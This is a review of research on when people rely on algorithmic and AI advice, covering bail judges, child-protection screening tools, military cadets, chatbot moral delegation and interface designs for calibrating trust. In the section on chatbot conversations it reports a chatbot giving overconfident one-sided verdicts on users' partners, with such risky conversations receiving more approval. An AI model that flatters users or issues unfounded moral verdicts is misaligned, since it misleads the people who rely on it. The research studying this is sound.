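Some judges and child-protection workers are better than the participants in the experiments described so far at telling when to follow an algorithm, but most of the judges in the largest study were not. These professionals might do better because they decide real cases, have relevant training and may have to answer for their mistakes. Most of the earlier participants were volunteers making imaginary decisions or solving puzzles.

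### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large US city, who decided in 37,855 cases whether a defendant would wait for trial in jail. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended jail for defendants with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for the rest. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to jail.

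It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes because, as in Green and Chen's research, nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released.

Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned cases to judges at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. If a judge released everyone below a certain score, the results would show how often such defendants commit misconduct (missing court or being arrested again). Few judges are that lenient, so the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge released, then extended the line to 100%. For all defendants, the line reached a misconduct rate of 14.7% at that point. They repeated this for different score cutoffs to get the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any level of release.

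They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so judges who agreed with the algorithm about who was riskier but preferred to jail more people did not count as less accurate.

By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

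A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7% with everyone released, the rate among the jailed defendants would have been only about 9%. The 9% estimate is very uncertain, and the true rate could be above 15.9%, but there is no sign that the judges as a group were jailing the riskier people.

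The result depends heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the researchers could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what they assumed about the people in jail. The result depends less on how far they extended the line. When they extended it only to the most lenient judge at each cutoff and made the assumptions least favorable to the algorithm beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

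The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a judge's override rate is a poor measure of skill. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographics such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), their release rates fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

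### What the bail research leaves out

Accuracy here means predicting misconduct, which is a reasonable standard for these judges because the law allows them to consider only that risk. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only new violent arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. But an arrest doesn't prove that someone committed a crime, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

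The biggest omission is defendants' liberty, because comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate takes for granted how many people should be in jail. A judge who jails 30% of defendants can score better than one who jails 5%, even though most of that 30% would probably have done nothing wrong if released.

Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7% and free about 1,950 more people a year. Incidents would still rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 for every 100 defendants, because more people would be free. Someone has to decide whether freeing 17 more people out of every 100 is worth one or two more missed court dates or arrests, and predicting misconduct more accurately wouldn't settle that.

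Judges who cared about racial fairness might also have accepted some loss of accuracy. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so concern for fairness probably doesn't explain why the others were inaccurate.

### Using a score to justify a decision

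Judges may also use a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts. The judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which helped them manage conflicting pressures to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public while restricting defendants as little as possible, and follow the law under public scrutiny.

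Court records that mention a risk score could exaggerate its influence. A judge might cite a high score when jailing one defendant and ignore a low score when jailing the next, without relying on either. Interviews are also limited because judges may not know or admit what influenced them.

A recommendation can also change what judges do by reducing the blame they face for mistakes. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and didn't receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, and Albright thinks this is because recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the algorithm recommended it, so the judge may have followed the recommendation without trusting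 it.

Other staff can influence a decision before the judge sees the score. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in the pretrial system, many of them officers who calculate the scores. In Virginia, the score depended partly on whether a defendant worked at least 20 hours a week. One officer said it mattered whether a job gave structure to someone's time, not whether they paid tax on it. An officer who counts informal work as employment changes the score without recording an override, so official override rates leave out some of the human judgment in the process.

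### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

Overrides look much better in child protection. Since August 2016, workers who screen reports of abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. When the score for predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", but a supervisor can approve an exception.

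For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how workers had responded, using 11,802 reports where investigation was optional. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores and for 15% of the others, which suggests the workers were right to send someone.

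Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of reports labeled "mandatory", and still investigated 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault.

The workers apparently didn't know about the fault, so they can't have been adjusting their trust to known errors. But they knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account, and they could open the county's records, where the entries that the tool had misread as zero were still correct. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they were used to reading those records themselves. Workers who started later might not do as well.

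Child welfare workers could also judge whether an old record still mattered. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 blog post by the research group GroupLens, describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse. The worker said "somebody who was in prison 10 years ago" had nothing to do with the present situation.

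A worker can decide not to follow the score without distrusting it. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, the worker may accept that a family is high-risk but see no need for another visit because someone investigated recently. Counting this as under-reliance would be a mistake, because the score was never meant to determine the whole decision.

### What workers did about racial disparities

The research behind that blog post, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared county workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) corrected the figures after the county supplied better data. In the corrected figures,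 the policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points for the workers' actual decisions.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

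Following the score alone would have led to many more investigations, which could by itself widen the gap in investigation rates. But the relative difference would also have been larger, with Black children 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16% when workers decided.

The first row of the table shows that the workers' gap was nearly the same before the tool arrived. The reduction in the paper's title therefore means that workers prevented an increase that full automation would have caused, not that they narrowed an existing disparity. The county says it never uses the tool to automate decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities. A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because some of the difference could reflect greater need.

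The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the new analysis, the score was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. Removals and repeat reports were also a poor standard for judging the workers, who weren't trying to predict them and whose own decisions could affect whether they happened.

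### A score that helped without being followed

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems by measuring what happened to the children. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 cases and gave child-protection workers access to a similar score for randomly selected families. Teams of about five discussed each report and could choose whether to consult the score when it was available.

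When teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores.

Their discussion notes suggest an explanation. The score already summarised a family's history, so the teams could focus more on what had changed and on the current allegation. They may also have considered how much a visit would help, which is different from how much danger a child is in. A family that social workers visited last month might have a high score but gain little from another visit.

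Measuring only how often the teams followed the score would have suggested that it made little difference. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is less certain than the fall in injuries, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so they had to estimate its results indirectly.

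### Cadets with a robot advisor

In the military field study mentioned earlier, *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US cadets with an average age of 19 worked with an advisor on simulated command tasks. The advisor was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. Both kinds of advisor gathered intelligence and analysed threats. The work lasted three months, so the cadets had far more experience of their advisor than participants in most experiments do.

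Afterwards, each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five options. These ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living (6 million deaths) to the reverse (4 million deaths). The advisor first recommended minimising total deaths. After the cadet answered again, the advisor recommended minimising civilian deaths.

After the first recommendation, 49% of cadets advised by a robot and 48% of those advised by a human changed their answers. With such small groups, the true difference could be about 25 points in either direction. Of the 30 cadets who changed, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. Every cadet heard the recommendations in the same order, and none answered repeatedly without advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway.

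Several cadets explained why they doubted the robot. One wrote that it was "a computer program and does not know moral correctness", and another that it was "useful for intel" but not trustworthy for advice. The second comment illustrates what Lee and See call specificity, since the cadet trusted the robot for one function but not for another. Cadets who doubted the human advisor gave more personal reasons, such as "He's an idiot."

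As in the online experiments, these doubts did not detectably reduce the robot's overall influence. There was no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the doubts were justified. A cadet who had seen the robot identify targets correctly for three months would still have had little evidence about its moral judgment.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Records of real chatbot conversations show what people ask outside a study. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One category covered users who handed moral judgments over to the chatbot. The researchers rated a case as moderate if the user regularly asked Claude to decide what was right or wrong, and as severe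 if the user did so systematically, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance.

Severe cases made up between 0.01% and 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 150 to 1,100. Two related problems concerned false beliefs and delegated actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software.

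In the moderate and severe cases of moral delegation, nearly all users asked for verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back against the answers. This is partly because the researchers were looking for users who let the chatbot decide, so users who argued with it were less likely to be included. We can't infer from these cases how often chatbot users in general challenge moral advice.

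Researchers can tell from conversation logs when a verdict goes beyond the evidence. In some conversations, the chatbot called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. This was overconfident whatever the partner is really like. Logs that include ratings can also show what users approve of. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average, which fits the experiments on flattery.

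But researchers can rarely tell from a log whether a moral verdict was right, or what the user did next. Someone who typed "you're right" might then have asked a friend and ignored the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user adopting a moral judgment at odds with their own values, but they could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation. People who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot did sometimes come back and express regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

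Their categories also measure whether a judgment was the user's own, not whether the user's trust was warranted. A user who always deferred to an excellent advisor would count as at risk, while one who stubbornly rejected good advice would not. To judge whether trust was warranted, researchers would need to know how good the verdicts were, perhaps by hearing from both people in a conflict, and then check whether users relied more on the better ones.

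### Why professionals might resist good advice

Under-reliance is more common in these records than in most of the laboratory experiments. The bail judges lost accuracy by rejecting advice, whereas participants in the moral and puzzle experiments often followed advice they should have ignored. There are several plausible reasons for the difference, but none of this research tested them directly.

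One difference is that people who ask a chatbot for advice have chosen to do so, often because they are unsure, while judges receive a score whether they want it or not. Judges are also experienced, like the forecasters who discounted algorithmic advice in research by Logg and colleagues.

Accountability may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people follow automated advice less blindly when they have to answer for the result. That pressure pushes a bail judge toward jailing people, because a released defendant who commits a violent crime may make the news, while a harmless person in jail looks like any other prisoner. But fear of blame can't fully explain the judges' decisions. For every 100 cases in the bail research, they jailed about ten people the algorithm would have released, but also released about nine it would have jailed.

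The effect of workload is harder to predict. Earlier research suggests that time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice, but the bail judges often overruled the algorithm in hearings that usually lasted under five minutes. Time pressure may have affected the quality of their overrides more than the number. Child-protection workers could look through a family's records, and those in the trial discussed each case as a team. By contrast, the bail judges generally decided alone, before the hearing, from a report that contained most of what they knew.

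Some of the contrast between the judges and the child-protection workers may come from the studies' different standards. Angelova and colleagues scored judges on what defendants did, while De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly checked whether workers noticed when the tool had miscalculated. Workers could be good at spotting a faulty score and still predict harm no better than a correct score does.

Training alone doesn't seem to protect people from bad advice, since about half the cadets changed their answers when an advisor told them to. The form of the advice may matter more. A risk score is closer to the one-line hints in the puzzle experiments, which persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. The child-protection workers could also compare the score with facts it didn't include. Someone asking a chatbot about a broken promise may also know facts the chatbot doesn't, such as how much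 the friend was counting on their help, but must realise that these facts matter before they can use them to question its answer.

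## Trials of interfaces meant to correct reliance

Designers can change what people see alongside an AI's advice, or when they see it, to help them follow good advice and reject bad advice. In most trials, these changes led people to follow more of both good and bad advice, or less of both. Explanations tended to increase how much advice people followed, and warnings tended to reduce it. Only a few designs reduced over-reliance (following bad advice) without visibly increasing under-reliance (rejecting good advice).

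### Confidence scores

A confidence score is an AI's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of answers with a score of 90% are right.

Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions, giving half its answers a confidence score of 90% and the other half 50%. If the scores are calibrated, the AI gets 45 of the first group right and 25 of the second, or 70 in all. A user who would be right 65% of the time in either group should follow the AI's 90% answers and rely on their own judgment for the rest. That user can expect 45 + 32.5 = 77.5 right answers, compared with 70 for the AI alone and 65 for the user alone.

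An AI that gave every answer a score of 70% would be calibrated if 70% of its answers were right, but the scores wouldn't help people decide which answers to follow. Useful scores must be accurate and also separate stronger answers from weaker ones.

Even a useful confidence score can't show which answers are wrong. If 45 of 50 answers scored at 90% are right, the five wrong ones have the same score as the rest. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives this as the reason confidence scores can calibrate people's trust without making their decisions more accurate. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) also found that scores helped people calibrate their trust, and concluded that better decisions may depend on whether the person knows things that make up for the AI's errors.

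### Scores that are too high or too low

Many AI systems give poorly calibrated confidence scores. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of poor calibration on 126 people who identified cities from photographs, choosing from three options. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence score differed between groups.

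| AI's average confidence score | AI's advice adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% (about right) | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 |

Most people relied on the AI's confidence scores without noticing they were wrong. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem. The groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, although their behaviour clearly did.

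In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence scores were too high, too low or about right. They also gave feedback on each practice answer and on the AI's overall performance. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they trusted its predictions less than participants in the first experiment had, with average trust of 4.4 instead of 5.2 for the overconfident AI and 4.4 instead of 5.0 for the underconfident one. People followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

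Participants' clearest mistake was losing trust in the underconfident AI, because learning that an AI's confidence scores are too low is a reason to follow it more often. They may have taken the bad scores as a sign that the AI was bad at the task, although its accuracy had not changed. The warnings came with feedback, and the two experiments ran separately, so it is hard to say how much the warnings alone contributed.

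### Whether better scores change what people do

If people take scores at face value, correcting the scores should improve their decisions even without a warning. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* In one experiment, 150 people saw the forecast chance of rain on each of 20 days and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and earned bonuses for approving loans that borrowers repaid and refusing the others.

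Calibration reduced the average gap between the forecasts and what happened from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But people's decisions tracked the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the original ones. The original gaps may have been too small to matter to people choosing from five levels of willingness.

Behavioural economics has a well-known finding that people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers then made the displayed forecasts more extreme to compensate. By their formula, an 80% chance appears as about 94%, and a 20% chance as about 13%. With this change, people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely, but their trust ratings stayed about the same.

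Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between forecasts and decisions, not whether the decisions were good, so we can't tell whether over-reliance or under-reliance changed. The exaggerated forecasts are also no longer calibrated. It would rain on only about 80 of every 100 days with a forecast of 94%, so anyone who took the forecasts literally would be too confident.

### Comparing the AI's chances with the user's own

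Someone who would otherwise be guessing between two options has good reason to follow an AI with a score of 60%, but someone with an 80% chance of being right alone does not. People often misjudge their own chances, so Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built a system to estimate them.

Participants used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They first judged 20 people without help. The system inferred the rules that each participant seemed to be using and let the participant correct them. For each new case, it found similar cases with known answers and calculated how often the participant's rules would have been right on them. It then compared this figure with the AI's confidence.

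The researchers tried three ways of using the comparison and analysed results from 289 people. One group saw both estimates. When a participant seemed more likely than the AI to be right, the second group had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the third saw the AI's explanation but not its recommendation.

These three groups were right 75.8%, 76.7% and 75.4% of the time. People who saw only the AI's confidence score were right 72.0% of the time, no better than people working alone (72.1%). The AI itself was right in 70% of cases. Only the second group's lead over the confidence-score group was statistically significant, though the other two came close.

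This is one of the better results for reducing over-reliance. The second and third groups agreed with wrong advice significantly less often than people who saw only a confidence score, and the first group showed a similar but weaker difference. None of the three agreed significantly less with right advice. But the trial was a weak test of under-reliance, because people working alone already gave the AI's answer in about 80% of the cases where it was right. When the AI was right but the system had rated the participant as more likely to be right, the group that couldn't see the recommendation did worse than the other two.

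About a quarter of the participants who saw both estimates (14 people) doubted that the system could judge their ability.

### Explanations

An explanation could help a user spot a bad recommendation by revealing a weak argument or a false claim. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three sets of questions with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A trial that counted only how often people followed good advice would therefore have made the explanations look helpful.

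Some kinds of explanation may correct reliance better than others. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. However, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something to check. The paper also cites research in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated false accounts of how a model reached its answer just as trustworthy as genuine ones.

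### Making people think first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to make users do some work before they can accept advice. For example, an interface may ask for the user's own answer first or delay the AI's recommendation.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. People tended to trust and prefer the designs that helped them less, so a company that chose an interface by asking users which they liked could pick a less effective one. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Such people are already somewhat harder to persuade, as the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues showed.

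*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to advice from GPT-4o, with 400 people in the US. All participants answered each question before seeing the advice, so the trial tested the effect of each change beyond that of answering first. The first change added a standard reminder to verify the information. The second used pink or red to highlight the words the model had generated with less certainty. The third removed the conclusion, so participants had to work it out from the model's argument.

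Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the US law-school entrance test, and the advice was right half the time. The first two columns of figures below come from the trial and cover cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last two show how often people would correctly follow or reject the advice if they behaved the same way with a different mix of good and bad advice.

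| Addition to the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Right choices if half the advice is right | Right choices if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Conclusion removed | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting words and removing the conclusion both made people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more correct advice, although that change could have been due to chance. If it was real, both interfaces would help users of a poor AI and harm users of a good one. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how reliable the AI is before choosing either.

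Only the reminder improved both figures. Bo and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. However, with three additions and two tasks, at least one result this strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if none of the additions worked. The reminder did not significantly improve that ratio in the second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. It is also unclear how the reminder would help people tell good advice from bad, since its wording is the same every time and participants did not spend much longer on advice that carried it. People may also stop noticing it after a few weeks.

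Bo and colleagues also measured participants' confidence before and after they read the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI than when they made the right one. A rise in a user's confidence after reading advice is therefore a poor sign that the advice was good.

### Showing where the AI is unsure

Uncertainty cues are meant to show people which parts of an answer to check. In the trial by Bo and colleagues, participants rated advice with highlighted uncertainty as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice, and followed it somewhat less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), however, reports a large experiment in which marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more overall, but no better at detecting its errors. This may be because people assume unmarked words are reliable,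 though a model can state a falsehood with little uncertainty about each word.

The same experiment tested marks on the connections between steps in the AI's reasoning. People who saw these marks clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI, although they did not agree with it more often. They seem to have used the marks as a substitute for checking. Marks on reasoning steps and a single rating for the whole answer both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

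Plain words may work better than colours. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people used a fictional AI search engine to answer medical questions. When the AI's answers included the phrase in the title, participants agreed with them less often but were more accurate, so the phrase must have led them to reject more wrong answers than right ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people judged a model's accuracy better when the wording of its answers matched its confidence.

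This depends on the model's expressed uncertainty being a useful signal of when it might be wrong. Language models did not show this in the kidney tests described earlier, and an AI that expresses doubt at the wrong times could be worse than one that never does.

### What a score would mean for a moral question

Questions about city photographs, rainfall, loans, incomes, jars of beans and logic all have answers that researchers can look up. If a chatbot said it was 80% confident that breaking a promise to a friend was acceptable, the meaning of that number would be much less clear.

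An 80% confidence rating on a chatbot's moral verdict could mean that the chatbot would give the same verdict in eight out of ten attempts, or that it predicts that 80% of people would agree. Researchers can check both. But many users would probably take the rating as an 80% chance that the verdict is right, which nobody can check without an answer key.

A score based on repeated attempts could be especially misleading. In tests by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, models usually gave the same verdict when they judged a post again, but they were about three times as likely to change it when the post retold the story in a different voice.

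Scores still make sense for the factual parts of a moral question, such as the chance that a transplant will succeed, and the system built by Ma and colleagues could help with those parts too. But it needs similar cases with known answers to estimate whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, so it could not do this for the promise.

In the experiments by Landes and colleagues and in *Justification optional*, described earlier, giving reasons for moral advice made no detectable difference to how much people followed it. But neither tested whether reasons help people tell good advice from bad.

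The evidence on deciding first is less direct. Many people in the earlier moral experiments changed a judgment they had already given, but those experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so we can't tell whether deciding first made the advice less influential.

Benk and Sokol suggest AI could help at an earlier stage. They distinguish between making a choice, choosing a strategy for making it, and identifying the relevant goals and options. Following an AI's advice is only one strategy. Someone who has made a promise to a friend could instead adopt a rule, such as breaking promises only in emergencies, or take a small step, such as ringing the friend first. Benk and Sokol would like AI systems to help people compare such strategies and notice missing options. They cite Ojewale and colleagues' *More is not better* (2026), on visual uncertainty cues, as a recent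 example of research that instead applies trust calibration to personal and legal decisions.

### Opposing arguments and expert disagreement

An interface could also follow each moral recommendation with the strongest case for the opposite choice. ChatGPT gave contradictory answers about the trolley problem, and people who read one of them tended to adopt its view without realising it. Someone who read both would at least know that the chatbot could argue either way, and might find a consideration the first answer left out.

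The evidence for this idea is indirect because the trials in this section did not test it on moral advice. It could also backfire. If almost everyone agrees about a case, an eloquent argument for the other side might lead people to reject good advice. A weak opposing argument could make the recommendation look better than it is. A fair trial would need both clear and contested cases, and opposing arguments of similar quality.

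A label showing how much experts disagree would avoid some of the problems with confidence scores, because researchers can check the level of disagreement without knowing the right answer. If a system predicts how experts will split instead of counting their answers, researchers can compare its predictions with the answers experts actually give.

Readers could still misuse the label. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* found that majorities can sway moral judgments, so a label showing that 80% of experts favour one side might lead people to defer to the experts instead of the AI. That helps only if the experts are more reliable. A label showing an even split seems safer, since people have no majority to follow and can see that the question is hard.

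### Systems that follow the user's own reasoning

Designers could instead build an AI that reasons as its user does. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many people want this when the stakes are high, and that researchers should develop ways to provide it. In their example, a doctor who must use an AI to allocate a kidney might prefer one that decides as the doctor would when calm and rested.

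Their survey asked 150 people in the US about three imaginary kinds of AI. The first could not explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but the second reasoned in a way that felt foreign, while the third reasoned like a thoughtful person. Participants were to assume that all three were equally accurate. In 5 of 16 areas, a statistically significant majority chose the third kind. Those five included advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting.

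Participants also rated qualities of AI for kidney allocation and self-driving cars, and most considered accuracy essential. More than a quarter considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter called this very desirable. Participants also ranked versions of the three kinds of AI, and their favourite reasoned like a human, was easy to understand and let users modify it.

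The survey covers moral tasks, but it measures stated preferences rather than reliance. Its wording may also have favoured the third kind of system, whose reasoning was described as mirroring "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem", while the second kind's reasoning could feel "unfamiliar or foreign". Participants had to treat the systems as equally accurate, so their answers don't show how much accuracy they would give up for familiar reasoning.

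Keswani and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties in building such a system. A language model's written reasoning often differs from the process that produced its answer, so a model could appear to share a user's reasoning without doing so. Many simpler models add up points for each fact about a patient, while people often use rules with thresholds. Keswani and colleagues propose asking people to make choices and explain them, then letting them inspect and edit the resulting model. Ma and colleagues' participants similarly corrected the rules that the system had inferred about their income predictions.

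People's stated reasons can also conflict with their actual choices. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring manager claims to value a range of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing candidates from elite universities. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the system should point out the conflict and ask the manager which to follow. This could also help with kidney decisions, where people sometimes depart from their usual answer on controversial pairs of patients. A system with a record of the usual answer could ask whether they had changed their minds or were just tired.

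Such a system would correct lapses, but it would share its user's blind spots. Suppose a committee member is right in 70 of 100 cases. If an AI is also right in 70 but makes different mistakes, the member may do better by working out who is right when they disagree. If the AI instead copies the member's reasoning perfectly, it makes the same 30 mistakes, so the two never disagree.

The member might still take that agreement as support. One of Ma and colleagues' participants said of the AI's estimates, "It made me feel very confident on those that we all agreed on." Agreement can justify more confidence only when the advisor reasons independently instead of copying the user's reasoning. A trial of these systems should therefore include cases where the user's rules lead to a clear mistake, to test whether the AI's agreement makes the user less likely to notice it.

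## Proposals to make trust depend on measured performance

Some proposals would test an AI system first and let the results determine what people may use it for, whereas in trials of interfaces each user decides how far to rely on the AI. These proposals have to specify what to measure, who measures it and what a good result permits. Most are clearer about what to measure than about how good a result needs to be.

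### Reliability without moral trust

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that people should rely on AI systems without trusting them morally. On their account, a trustworthy person is reliable and also does the right thing for the right reasons. They think an AI can follow a moral rule but can't appreciate why it matters, because that takes either an understanding of moral norms or emotions that motivate people to follow them. Calling AI "trustworthy" therefore encourages people to credit it with a character it doesn't have. They recommend using the word only when it means something more than "reliable".

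They also argue that a moral character wouldn't help much. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the child-protection score described earlier. Even if a morally perfect person produced the scores, a child-protection worker would still need to know whether a particular score was accurate, because good intentions don't reveal which facts predict harm to a child.

Character matters more to trust when there is no track record. For example, someone might let their partner cut their hair for the first time because the partner is considerate and will take care. Dorsch and Deroy think people don't need to rely on character with AI, because developers can test a system on cases with known outcomes. They limit this part of their argument to systems that can be tested this way. A chatbot's verdict on a broken promise has no known outcome to check it against, so their argument doesn't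 establish that a reliability score would be enough there.

For the screening tool, they propose showing a confidence score beside the original score. A worker would respond differently to a score of 18 out of 20 with 80% confidence than to the same score with 20% confidence. The tool would also give a reason, such as a parent's recent drug charges, and show how much the confidence score would fall without that reason. The tool would calculate the confidence score and the worker would decide what to do with it, so no score would automatically permit or forbid anything.

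### What an F1 score leaves out

One measure Dorsch and Deroy suggest is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that needed a flag, and recall is the share of cases needing a flag that the tool flagged.

Suppose 20 of 100 reports concern children who need help. Tool A flags 25 reports, including 15 of those 20. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. Tool B flags fewer reports and has the same F1 score.

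| Tool | Reports flagged | Children found | Families flagged wrongly | Children missed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| B | 16 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.67 |

Tool A finds three more children and wrongly flags six more families. Someone has to decide whether finding those children justifies wrongly flagging those families. The F1 score makes it easy to miss that decision because it gives both kinds of error the same weight.

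An average can also hide which cases go wrong. A tool might be right in 90% of 1,000 cases overall, but in 95% of the 900 involving families who have lived in the county for years and only 45% of the 100 involving families who have just moved there, perhaps because their records are elsewhere. A worker who saw only the 90% figure would trust the tool too much in cases involving new families.

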